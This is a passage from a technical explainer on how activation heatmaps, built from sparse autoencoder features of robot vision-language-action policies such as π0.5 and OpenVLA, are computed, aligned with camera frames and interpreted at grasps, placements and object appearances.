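# Activation heatmaps aligned with camera frames for inspecting features in robot manipulation policies

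## Robot policies, episodes and learned features

An activation heatmap is a chart of how strongly a neural network's internal features respond over time. When the network controls a robot, researchers can place the chart directly under the robot's camera frames, so that each column lines up with the frame from the same moment. For example, the frames might show a robot arm reaching down, gripping a bowl, carrying it across the table and releasing it onto a plate. The row for one feature might be bright only when the gripper closes on the bowl and when it opens over the plate.

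*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) describes a feature that behaves this way, number 1129 in their catalogue. It switches on twice in tasks with one object to move and four times in tasks with two. The method found this feature without any labels for grasps. The feature's row in the heatmap is a clue to what the network represents, and much of the research on such heatmaps tries to establish how reliable that clue is.

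### What the policy takes in and puts out

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Many VLAs also take the current positions of the robot's joints. To build a VLA, developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recorded demonstrations. An episode is one attempt at a task, made up of a sequence of timesteps that each contain one observation and its action.

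Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at timestep $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action at $t$ together with the $H$ actions after it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the probability of the demonstrated actions, given the observation and the instruction. The formula has no term for bowls or grasps, so if a VLA represents a grasp internally, it is probably because doing so helps to predict the actions.

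The network represents everything as tokens. Each token is one position in the input or output, such as an image patch, a word or part of an action. The Stanford study examines two VLAs that produce actions in very different ways.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two parts. Its backbone, a vision-language model called PaliGemma with about 2 billion parameters, reads the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state. A separate action expert with 300 million parameters writes the actions. The expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a block of 50 consecutive actions, using a technique called flow matching. Information flows one way only: the expert draws on the backbone, and no token in the backbone draws on the expert. A backbone feature that rises at a grasp therefore can't be an echo of the motion that the expert is composing at that moment.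 It could still follow the position of the arm, which is among the backbone's inputs.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source model with no separate expert. One language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, handles both perception and action. It takes a single image and an instruction and outputs one action of seven numbers, which move and turn the gripper and open or close it. The developers divided each number's range into 256 bins so that the model could write an action as it would a short string of words. The bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training actions, so that a few extreme motions don't make every bin wider. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 free slots for new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least used entries. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the model's input as a single sequence that combines 256 image-patch vectors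 with the instruction.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Each layer of a VLA outputs one list of numbers per token, called an activation vector. In the π0.5 backbone, each vector has 2,048 numbers. The image patches alone account for 768 tokens at each timestep, so one layer outputs more than 1.5 million numbers per timestep. Swann and colleagues mostly average a timestep's vectors into one, a step called mean-pooling, which still leaves 2,048 numbers.

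Plotting those 2,048 coordinates as rows would not reveal one that becomes active specifically at the grasp. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that almost every coordinate is non-zero at almost every step, and that none has a meaning a person could name.

The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were zero 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their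 directions as a pentagon.

In the pentagon arrangement, features can interfere with one another when they are on together. The five directions can be drawn as arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, projecting the stored pair of numbers onto each arrow gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting the small and negative values to zero recovers the right answer. But if features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, their sum points along arrow 2. The projection then gives 0.62 for feature 2, which is off, and only 0.19 each for features 1 and 3. The arrangement is useful only because such combinations are rare. The two stored numbers are also hard to interpret individually, since each mixes at least four of the five features.

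A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so wide layers have room for far more features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats superposition as a recovery problem, and studies how wide a layer must be, and what method is needed, to read the feature values despite the interference.

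Swann and colleagues record the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of the network reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible transformation to such a space and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates entirely but leave the model's behavior the same. So even without superposition, there is no reason to expect coordinate 417 to mean anything by itself.

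This second argument matters because the superposition account is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the canonical evidence for it, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative firing separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. These results apply to neurons, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's, define as hidden units inside one of the network's intermediate blocks, measured after a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. The residual stream has no such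 units, so the results don't show that its coordinates are readable.

They do suggest plotting a robot policy's neurons directly, but the evidence from robots is so far discouraging. Ahmed and colleagues looked for internal quantities whose names, chosen on one set of runs, stayed precise on new starting conditions and on a new task. They found such quantities among the learned features but none among the same policy's neurons. However, their test matched activity against a fixed list of concepts, so a neuron with a clear role that wasn't on the list would have failed.

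### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the policy, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for a language model, gives the plain form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

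The encoder, on the left, turns the activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ with one strength per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder, on the right, uses these strengths to build $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, with one direction $v_i$ per feature, so $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i v_i$. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength $z_i$ at each input. The heatmap uses colour to show these strengths across the timesteps of an episode.

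Training needs no labels. With directions of length one, the SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large store of recorded vectors. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, punishes using many features at once. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features on.

Ahmed and colleagues use this version. Swann and colleagues instead fix the number of active features:

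$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x}))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the activation vector after centring and scaling to length one. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. In the π0.5 backbone, $k$ is 100 out of 2,048 features, and in the action expert it is 64 out of 1,024. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term, weighted at 1/32, which trains long-inactive features on whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct. With TopK, a feature can drop to zero on the heatmap because $k$ others scored higher, even if its own score has barely changed.

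A small example makes the steps concrete. Let the activation vector be $x = (0.1,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$, and let the dictionary hold four directions:

$$v_1 = (1, 0, 0),\quad v_2 = (0, 1, 0),\quad v_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8),\quad v_4 = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$$

This example ignores scaling and uses a simple encoder that scores each feature by projecting $x$ onto its direction. The scores are 0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and −1.22. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only feature 3, so $z = (0, 0, 2, 0)$. The decoder returns $2v_3 = (0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$, and the squared error is 0.01. Feature 3 alone accounts for both large coordinates of $x$, and feature 2 scored 1.2 only because its direction overlaps with that of feature 3. With $k = 2$, the encoder would keep both features and the decoder would overshoot, returning $(0,\ 2.4,\ 1.6)$ with a squared error of 1.45. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce this double counting.

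Ahmed and colleagues give an invented six-number code, $(0.8,\ 0,\ 1.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5)$, for a robot that is still lowering its arm toward a black bowl. The three non-zero entries stand for the arm approaching the bowl, the gripper closing next and the arm going down next. The zeros stand for the gripper being near the bowl, the bowl being grasped and the bowl being lifted. Together, the six values describe a policy that is about to close its gripper too early.

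Real dictionaries come without such captions. Swann and colleagues write on their project page that there is no theoretical guarantee that a learned direction matches a single human concept, and they treat interpretability as something to test. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and that an SAE can capture these only in pieces. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a robot policy's features are perfectly separated, since a policy can succeed at a task without any general understanding of it.

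Researchers also disagree about how large the dictionary should be. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the dictionary should be wider than the layer. Ahmed and colleagues make theirs several times wider. Swann and colleagues match the layer's width for π0.5, because in their trials larger dictionaries filled up with features that never activated, and the remaining features were no easier to interpret. They attribute this to the small amount of robot data available. A dictionary as wide as the layer can still find sparse directions, but it can't separate all the features that superposition would pack into the layer.

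Simpler tools than the SAE include principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Swann and colleagues report that in preliminary work those directions did not correspond to tasks, sub-tasks or task completion. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, works well when researchers already have labels for what they want to find, while the SAE suits those who don't yet know what to look for.

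### The recorded episodes

One of the Stanford study's two main collections of episodes comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. It contains 1,693 episodes covering 40 tasks, with 273,465 timesteps, or about 160 per episode. The tasks share only about 20 visual environments, so a feature that responds in hundreds of LIBERO episodes may have done so in only a few different settings.

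DROID consists of recordings of robot arms in many real-world settings. Swann and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 of its roughly 75,000 episodes, including 1,750 successes and 250 failures. This subset has 1,545 different instructions and 567,088 timesteps. Its episodes average about 280 timesteps and vary much more in length than LIBERO's. The version of π0.5 they studied had been trained on the full DROID dataset, and they used the subset only to record and analyse activations.

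For OpenVLA, the study uses a smaller subset of 428 episodes from ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, one part of the benchmark. The paper's appendix lists a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on a different part, LIBERO-Spatial, but then describes LIBERO-Goal as matching the model's fine-tuning data. This inconsistency makes the comparison between the two VLAs less reliable.

### From reading texts to watching episodes

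Naming features by what activates them comes from research on language models. A researcher reads the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and writes down what they have in common. If every passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher names the feature after it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* points to two advantages of working with language models and vision-language models: the model's output helps reveal what a feature means, and large annotated collections are available for checking the guess.

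A robot policy outputs motion, and a list of joint positions or gripper displacements is hard for a reader to interpret. The instruction stays the same throughout the episode, so it can't explain why a feature's activation rises halfway through. Swann and colleagues therefore interpret features using the recorded episode, with its observations and actions, instead of text. They call a feature interpretable when its activation consistently rises and falls with an event that a person can identify or a visual state of the scene, both within one episode and across many.

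The Activation Viewer is a heatmap that shows 50 to 100 features from a single layer over one episode, with each feature as a row aligned with the camera frames. Researchers look for two patterns. Short bursts of activation that coincide with grasps, placements or the appearance of an object may indicate a general feature, which responds to the same kind of event in many scenes. Activation that lasts for almost the whole episode may indicate a memorized feature, which is tied to a few episodes.

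## How the heatmap is computed and matched to the frames

To make an activation heatmap, researchers record the output of one layer of the policy at each timestep of an episode, average the vectors of all tokens into one, and pass the result through the SAE. This gives a matrix with one row per timestep and one column per feature. They keep the most active features, transpose the matrix so that time runs from left to right, colour the cells by activation, and place the camera frames above the heatmap. Each step discards some information, and some steps can shift or distort the apparent match between a feature and an event.

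### Recording one layer

Swann and colleagues attach a hook to each layer they study. A hook is code that runs whenever the layer runs, and here it copies the residual stream after the layer has added all its results. In π0.5, the backbone and the action expert have 18 layers each, and Swann and colleagues record layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both. In OpenVLA, they record five of the 32 layers.

The choice of layer limits what a heatmap can mean. Swann and colleagues found the clearest features in backbone layers 5 and 11, while the rows from layer 0 closely resembled those from the raw input. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* points out that the policy discards the backbone's final output, at layer 17, and the action expert never reads it. A feature recorded there might track every grasp perfectly but be unable to affect the robot's actions.

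Two heatmaps from the same layer can also show different computations. For OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues record activations on the input tokens, whereas the event-grounded study records them while the model generates its action tokens.

### Averaging the tokens

Each of the three camera slots in the π0.5 backbone supplies 256 of the 768 image tokens, and the instruction and the joint state add more. Let $x_{t,n}$ be the vector of token $n$ at timestep $t$, and let $N$ be the number of tokens. Mean-pooling replaces them all with

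$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{t,n}$$

An episode of $T$ timesteps then becomes a matrix with $T$ rows and 2,048 columns.

One reason to pool is storage. A number in standard 32-bit precision takes up 4 bytes, so keeping every image token from a single backbone layer for the 567,088 timesteps of the DROID subset would take

$$567{,}088 \times 768 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 3.57 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

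This agrees with Swann and colleagues' figure of about 3.5 terabytes. Using one vector per timestep removes the factor of 768 and reduces the total to about 4.6 gigabytes. They also argue that the timestep is the natural unit for robot data because it pairs one observation with one action, while a single image patch means little by itself.

Pooling hides where a response came from. Suppose a mug covers 12 of the 768 patches, each of those 12 vectors has a component of 6.4 along some feature's direction, and the other patches have none. The average over the image tokens is 12 × 6.4 / 768 = 0.1, the same as if every patch had a component of 0.1. So a pooled trace can't show whether one object or the whole scene caused the response, or which camera it came from. Swann and colleagues describe one feature that strengthens as the target object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. That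 description depends on looking at the frames, because patches from the main camera could have produced the same pooled trace.

Text has even less weight, because the roughly 21 text tokens per timestep make up less than 3% of the vectors in the average. The third camera slot is empty in both the LIBERO and DROID set-ups, so an average over all positions gives about a third of its weight to that empty slot. The event-grounded study checked whether such positions mattered by recomputing its backbone feature rankings without the empty slot and the text padding. Switching off the top features one at a time still left the policy's success rate close to normal, as before. The check did not cover the shapes of the traces.

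The result also depends on whether researchers average before or after encoding. Swann and colleagues average the vectors and then encode the result. The event-grounded study trains its SAEs on individual tokens, encodes each token and then averages the strengths at each timestep. Suppose two tokens score +3 and −3 on a feature. Ignoring any scaling, averaging first gives a score of 0, so the feature is off. Encoding first turns the −3 into 0 and keeps the 3, for an average strength of 1.5. The limit on active features also makes the order matter, because a feature that is among the strongest for one word can fall outside the limit when that word's vector is averaged with 788 others.

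Swann and colleagues also tried a compromise, averaging each camera's patches separately and keeping every text token. That leaves about 23 vectors per timestep, or roughly 107 gigabytes for one layer of the DROID subset. The heatmap then has several rows for each feature, with the cameras above the words. In one episode, where the robot takes a ladle out of a black pot and puts the lid on, feature 225 stayed at zero on both cameras but was strong on the nouns of the instruction, which a pooled trace could not have shown.

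The same feature also shows that a word's row can reflect more than language. Its strength on "black" and "pot" peaked when the wrist camera was over the pot, although the instruction never changed. The vectors for those words could vary over time only because the network had mixed in information from other tokens, such as the images. Swann and colleagues found these finer-grained features harder to interpret than the pooled ones. Fewer than ten per layer showed signs of being general, and those often activated most on "the" or "and".

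### What pooling does to the policy's behavior

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured how much of the information a policy needs is kept after pooling. They replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction during closed-loop rollouts, where the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, and counted how often the robot still completed its task. One type of SAE reconstructed each token separately, while the other reconstructed the average across tokens and copied it to every token position.

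| Policy | No replacement | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action layers) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens. The last three rows are VLAs of other designs. Pooling ruins performance for two of the five policies, makes almost no difference for two others, and works much better than per-token processing for X-VLA. The event-grounded study cites an earlier version of this paper for the view that per-token processing is essential. The revised results support that view only for π0.5's action expert and OpenVLA-OFT.

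The answer also varies by layer within π0.5. In the backbone, Grant and colleagues found that the pooled reconstruction gave no successes at layers 0 to 12, but 60–85% success at layers 14 to 17. Swann and colleagues found their clearest features at layers 5 and 11, which are both in the range where the pooled reconstruction failed.

This is less of a problem for heatmaps than it looks. Copying one average to every position erases the differences between tokens, and a policy may need those differences even when the average's rise and fall is easy to read. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit, the collapse disappeared. In one matched test per model, success with the pooled SAE rose from 0% to 73% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% on GR00T and from 3% to 100% on X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5.

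Grant and colleagues also compared the SAE codes of neighbouring timesteps at one layer. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point the same way, was 0.852 with pooling and 0.857 without it, so the pooled codes changed from step to step about as much as the per-token ones. They conclude that the damage occurs when the pooled reconstruction is put back into the policy. None of these tests measures whether people can label pooled traces correctly.

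The choice between a pooled and a per-token SAE can also depend on what the researcher is looking for. X-VLA runs well on pooled reconstructions of its action layers, but pooling worked poorly in a test of its language pathway. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and tried to restore the goal by adding the missing signal to the activations. The robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes when the signal passed through a per-token SAE, but in only 2 of 90 when they averaged the signal and passed it through a pooled SAE. A pooled heatmap may therefore be good enough for following the phases of a movement but poor for finding the object that the instruction names.

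### From the feature matrix to coloured rows

Encoding a LIBERO episode of 160 timesteps with a dictionary of 2,048 features produces 327,680 activation strengths. The SAE allows at most 100 active features per timestep, so at least 95% of these strengths are zero. The ranking method determines which features appear in the Activation Viewer's 50 to 100 rows.

A feature that stays at 0.05 for all 160 timesteps has a higher average than one that is zero except for a ten-step burst at 0.4 (0.05 against 0.025), but the second has a higher peak. If the viewer had room for only one row, ranking by average would hide the burst. Different rankings can select very different features in practice. At OpenVLA's last layer, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* found only 5% overlap between the five features with the highest average strength and the five that changed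 most distinctly around events.

A feature missing from the heatmap may therefore still be active, and the set of rows changes from one episode to the next. To follow a feature across episodes, a researcher has to look it up by its number.

Feature strengths are relative to the length of the activation vector. Swann and colleagues scale both the activation vectors and the dictionary directions to length one, so a strength of 0.4 means that the feature's contribution is 40% as long as the scaled vector. If the rest of the vector grows before scaling while this contribution stays the same, the feature's trace falls.

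Colour adds another layer of scaling. A common choice is to divide each row by its own maximum:

$$c_{t,i} = \frac{z_{t,i}}{\max_{s} z_{s,i}}$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at timestep $t$, and $c_{t,i}$ sets the brightness of the cell. Every row reaches full brightness somewhere, so a feature that peaks at 0.4 and one that peaks at 0.04 look equally strong, and small fluctuations in the weak one can look like a series of events. With one colour scale for the whole heatmap, the weak feature would reach at most a tenth of full brightness, and a reader might miss it. Printing each row's maximum beside it would avoid both problems.

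The better scale depends on the comparison. Swann and colleagues normalise the activations when they compare SAEs trained from different random starting points, because they want to know whether the same pattern over time recurs. The event-grounded study uses a shared scale for a different kind of heatmap, which plots event types against 60 features, so that readers can compare scores between features.

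A feature that activates weakly can still be meaningful. One feature that Swann and colleagues describe has an average peak activation of 0.037, but it activates only within the first 20 timesteps of an episode, whatever the task. They think it represents the robot's starting position.

### Placing the camera frames

In their published figures, Swann and colleagues show main-camera and wrist-camera images at equal intervals from the first timestep to the last, with the traces underneath. The main camera shows where the arm is on the table, and the wrist camera shows what is between the gripper's fingers.

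The traces have a value at every timestep, but there are only eight frames, evenly spaced from the first timestep to the last. In an average LIBERO episode of 161.5 timesteps, the frames are (161.5 − 1) / 7 ≈ 23 timesteps apart, at about steps 0, 23, 46, 69 and so on. A ten-step burst from step 50 to step 59 falls between two frames. If a ten-step burst is equally likely to start at any step, the chance that it includes a frame is about 10 in 23, or 43%. In an average DROID episode of 283.5 timesteps, the frames are about 40 timesteps apart and the chance drops to 25%.

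If the gripper is open in one frame and closed in the next, the grasp could have happened up to 20 timesteps away from the burst between them, even though a reader will naturally place it at the burst. To guarantee at least one frame inside every ten-step burst, the LIBERO episode would need 18 frames and the DROID episode 30.

The width of the images causes a smaller error. If eight thumbnails sit edge to edge above the heatmap, the centre of the first one is a sixteenth of the way along the time axis, although the image comes from timestep 0. In the average LIBERO episode, that offset is ten timesteps, which is as long as the whole burst. The last thumbnail is off by the same amount in the other direction. Thin lines from each image to its exact column would show which timestep it comes from.

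Another solution is to choose the frames after finding the event. For each moment of interest, the event-grounded study uses a strip of five frames, at −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 timesteps from that moment. The strip shows whether the fingers are closing or already closed, but it leaves out the rest of the episode.

### Whose motion the frames show

The frames may show motion that the policy did not produce. Swann and colleagues write on their project page that they collect activations during rollouts, but the appendix of their paper specifies episodes from the LIBERO and DROID datasets. They feed the policy the recorded observation from each timestep and copy its activations. The robot never carries out the actions that the policy proposes, so those actions don't affect the next observation.

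Suppose the demonstrator closes the gripper at step 60 and a feature bursts at the same step. The burst shows that the feature responds to this observation, but not that the policy was carrying out a grasp, since the policy might have proposed moving the arm somewhere else. The burst also can't have caused the grasp in the frames, because the grasp happened before the policy processed the images. Likewise, the failed episodes in the DROID subset are failures of whoever or whatever controlled the robot during recording.

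Both versions of π0.5 had also trained on the dataset their episodes came from, so these heatmaps show how the policy responds to scenes from its training data. Features tied to a single recorded episode may well appear.

However, replay needs neither a simulator nor a robot, and every policy can process the same images, so heatmaps can be compared directly across layers and policies. The policy can also run at every timestep, so each column of the heatmap holds a new measurement.

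Grant and colleagues record closed-loop rollouts instead, as does the event-grounded study, which uses 50 per task. The motion in these frames results from the policy's own actions, including its mistakes, and a burst of activation just before a grasp could have helped cause it. The disadvantage is that the frames soon differ between two policies, or between two attempts by the same policy. Closed-loop recording also makes the time axis harder to read, because many policies don't compute a new plan at every timestep.

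### Action chunks and denoising steps

π0.5 predicts actions in blocks of 50, called action chunks. In Swann and colleagues' simulated steering experiments, the robot executes only the first five actions before the policy receives new images and predicts another 50. At that rate, an average LIBERO episode of 161.5 timesteps would require about 33 runs of the network. A backbone heatmap of such an episode has a new value in every fifth column, and the columns between must be blank or repeat the last value.

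On a real robot, the gaps can be much longer. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* runs π0.5 on hardware at 30 control steps per second and requests a new chunk only every 50 steps, so a ten-second episode of 300 steps contains six runs of the network. If an object slips just after one of these runs, no feature in the policy can respond for more than a second and a half, even if the frames clearly show the slip.

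Each time the policy plans, the action expert processes 50 action tokens in each of ten refinement (denoising) steps, so a single layer produces 500 vectors. To get one vector per plan, Swann and colleagues record only the last denoising step and average its tokens. They place the result at timestep $t$, the moment of the observation, but the tokens represent the actions from $t$ to $t + 49$, almost a third of an average LIBERO episode.

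The event-grounded study labels each vector with the observation's timestep $t$, the denoising step and the token's position in the chunk. It then assigns action token $j$, counting from zero, to timestep $t + j$. If the policy plans at step 100, token 12 belongs in column 112, under the frame in which the robot carries out that action. However, the policy computed the value at step 100, before it received that frame.

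When several vectors belong to the same timestep, the study averages their strengths. The policy makes a new plan every five steps, so if researchers kept the actions that the robot never executed, up to ten overlapping chunks would cover a single timestep. The heatmap cell would then average plans made from up to ten different observations.

These conventions can move the same response to different parts of the heatmap. If a feature is active only on the action token for closing the gripper, and the gripper closes at step 120, token-by-token alignment shows the activation at step 120. With pooling and a new plan at every timestep, that token enters the average as early as step 71, at a fiftieth of its full weight. The row may therefore appear to anticipate the grasp by 49 timesteps solely because of the averaging. OpenVLA largely avoids this problem because it predicts one action per image.

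## What the traces show at grasps, placements and object appearances

The most detailed published interpretations of these heatmaps come from layer 5 of the π0.5 backbone. Swann and colleagues refer to the features by number, as in F1129. The numbering is separate for each SAE, so F128 in the LIBERO dictionary is unrelated to F128 in the DROID dictionary.

### Four rows for one pick-and-place episode

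F1129 switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it places it. Three other LIBERO features are active during much of the rest of the episode. F128 ramps up before the grasp, as the object enters and moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. F1902 strengthens roughly linearly as the robot carries the object to the goal. F445 switches on as the gripper approaches the place where the object belongs.

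The table shows these four features over an idealised episode in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. The step numbers are invented, but the order and shapes follow the published descriptions.

| Timesteps | What the frames show | F128 | F1129 | F1902 | F445 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Arm moves toward the bowl | off | off | off | off |
| 31–50 | Bowl enters the wrist view and moves to its centre | rising | off | off | off |
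| 51–60 | Gripper closes on the bowl | falling | on | off | off |
| 61–105 | Arm carries the bowl | off | off | rising | off |
| 106–120 | Bowl nears the plate | off | off | near its peak | on |
| 121–130 | Gripper opens over the plate | off | on | off | falling |
| 131–160 | Arm withdraws | may switch on again | off | off | off |

F1129 is the easiest row to start from because its two bursts divide the episode into a reach, a carry and a withdrawal. If the task has a second object, the sequence repeats, so F1129 has four onsets, with a stretch of F1902 activity between the onsets of each pair. F445 is weaker in these longer tasks and responds mainly to the second placement.

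The repetition is better evidence than any single match. A feature that followed elapsed time might switch on at the grasp by chance in one episode, but it would not switch on two more times for each object added to the task. Swann and colleagues also report that all four features behave the same way across scenes and goal objects. However, they chose these four as some of the most general in the dictionary, and most of the features their classifier sorted are tied to a few episodes.

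Each of the four features is active in more than 99% of the LIBERO episodes, even though the robot carries nothing in some of them. Two such tasks, turning on a stove and opening a drawer, make up about 5% of the episodes, so the "transport" feature must be active at some point in most episodes of those tasks. These activations may be faint, because the 99% figure counts any strength above zero. Even so, the features' names describe when they are strongest, not every time they are active.

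The rise in F1902's trace may reflect closeness to the goal, as Swann and colleagues interpret it, or time since the grasp. Both would produce the same ramp when a robot carries an object at a steady speed, because the robot gets closer in proportion to the time elapsed. An episode in which the arm paused halfway would distinguish the two. Steering supports the closeness reading, since strengthening F1902 sent the arm straight to the goal without a grasp.

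F128 is labeled "pre-grasp alignment", but it can switch on again after the placement, when no grasp is coming, if the arm returns to a position directly above the object. "Gripper above an object" would cover both cases.

F128's late ramp fits what *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found about distance in MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation. Two linear probes, one fitted to distances under 15 cm and the other to distances from 15 to 70 cm, used almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity 0.04). Erasing 32 directions that carried the long-range signal reduced the far probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the near probe still reached 0.71. The same two-scale pattern appeared in π0.5 on DROID recordings. A feature that stays low for most of the approach and rises only near the end could belong to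 the short-range code. However, Swann and colleagues describe F128 from the camera frames, not from measured distances.

F445 switches on during the approach to the final placement, before the robot lets go. They call it "task completion" and suggest that it represents the success of the whole task. But LIBERO's recordings are demonstrations of completed tasks, so success always follows the approach to the last placement. The trace therefore supports only the narrower description that F445 is active near the final placement.

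### Grasps in real-world recordings

The traces are less regular in DROID's more varied scenes. F158 switches on more often per episode than any other feature in either layer-5 dictionary. In one episode where the robot moves eight bottles onto a plate, F158 switches on 16 times, each time as a bottle enters the wrist camera's view or as the plate becomes visible during a grasp.

Eight evenly spaced frames can't show all 16 events, so a reader has to look up the frame at each onset to check this. Swann and colleagues call F158 a "sub-task checkpoint" because it marks the transitions between approaching, acquiring and delivering an object. But in this episode every onset coincides with something relevant coming into view, so a purely visual explanation fits just as well.

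F399 and F586 both respond to grasps, and their rows are most informative when read together. F399 is active while the gripper closes, switches off while the robot carries the object, and becomes active again at placement. It is the closest DROID counterpart to F1129, but its bursts have noisier starts and ends. F586 responds to pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges, sugar packets, utensil handles and towels, and it stays active throughout the grip. When the robot picks up a towel, both rows brighten as the fingers close, but only F586 stays bright during the carry.

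On wider objects, such as cans and blocks, F586 reaches only about half its usual strength. Swann and colleagues think it may encode how far apart the fingers are. Scaling each row to its own maximum would hide this difference, so comparing the two episodes requires raw values or a shared colour scale.

F165 is active when the wrist camera shows the target object between the open jaws, usually just after F158 becomes active. In some episodes it also activates early, when the gripper passes over other objects before the task has begun. Swann and colleagues call these early activations spurious, but if the feature represents any object between open jaws, and not just the target, they are correct responses and the feature's label is too specific.

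DROID's general features also activate more weakly on average than LIBERO's. Swann and colleagues suggest that this is because DROID's features encode more abstract concepts, but the scaling offers a simpler explanation. The active features together reconstruct a vector of length one, and DROID has more features active at once, so each one tends to be weaker.

### When an object comes into view

Some features track a type of object more than a phase of the movement. DROID's F322 activates most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in one office, and more weakly for chess boards in unrelated scenes. The weaker activations show that chess contributes to the response. Someone who looked only at the strongest episodes would probably conclude that the policy had memorized the office.

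F1381 responds to lids, including metal and glass pot lids, paper-cup lids and a green plastic one. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid" (86%). It is also active in 336 episodes whose instructions don't, about three-quarters of all the episodes that activate it. Swann and colleagues attribute these to instructions that involve a lid without naming it, such as one to move a pot and open it, which the robot does by grasping the lid. They don't report how many of the 336 episodes are like this, but if most are, the feature depends on what the cameras show and not on the word.

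The paper describes F1381 as active during the grasp of a lid, but its trace can't tie the feature to the grasp specifically. On average, the feature stays on for 99% of the episode in one unbroken stretch, so the heatmap shows a solid bar through the approach, grasp and withdrawal. This fits the presence of a lid in the scene better than the grasp. The evidence that the feature relates to lids comes from which episodes activate it, and aligning the trace with the frames adds almost nothing.

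Pooling leaves a further doubt, since nothing in the trace ties the response to the patches that show the lid. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) keeps every image, text and state token separate. It also gives each feature several coordinates, with a method called a block-sparse featurizer:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

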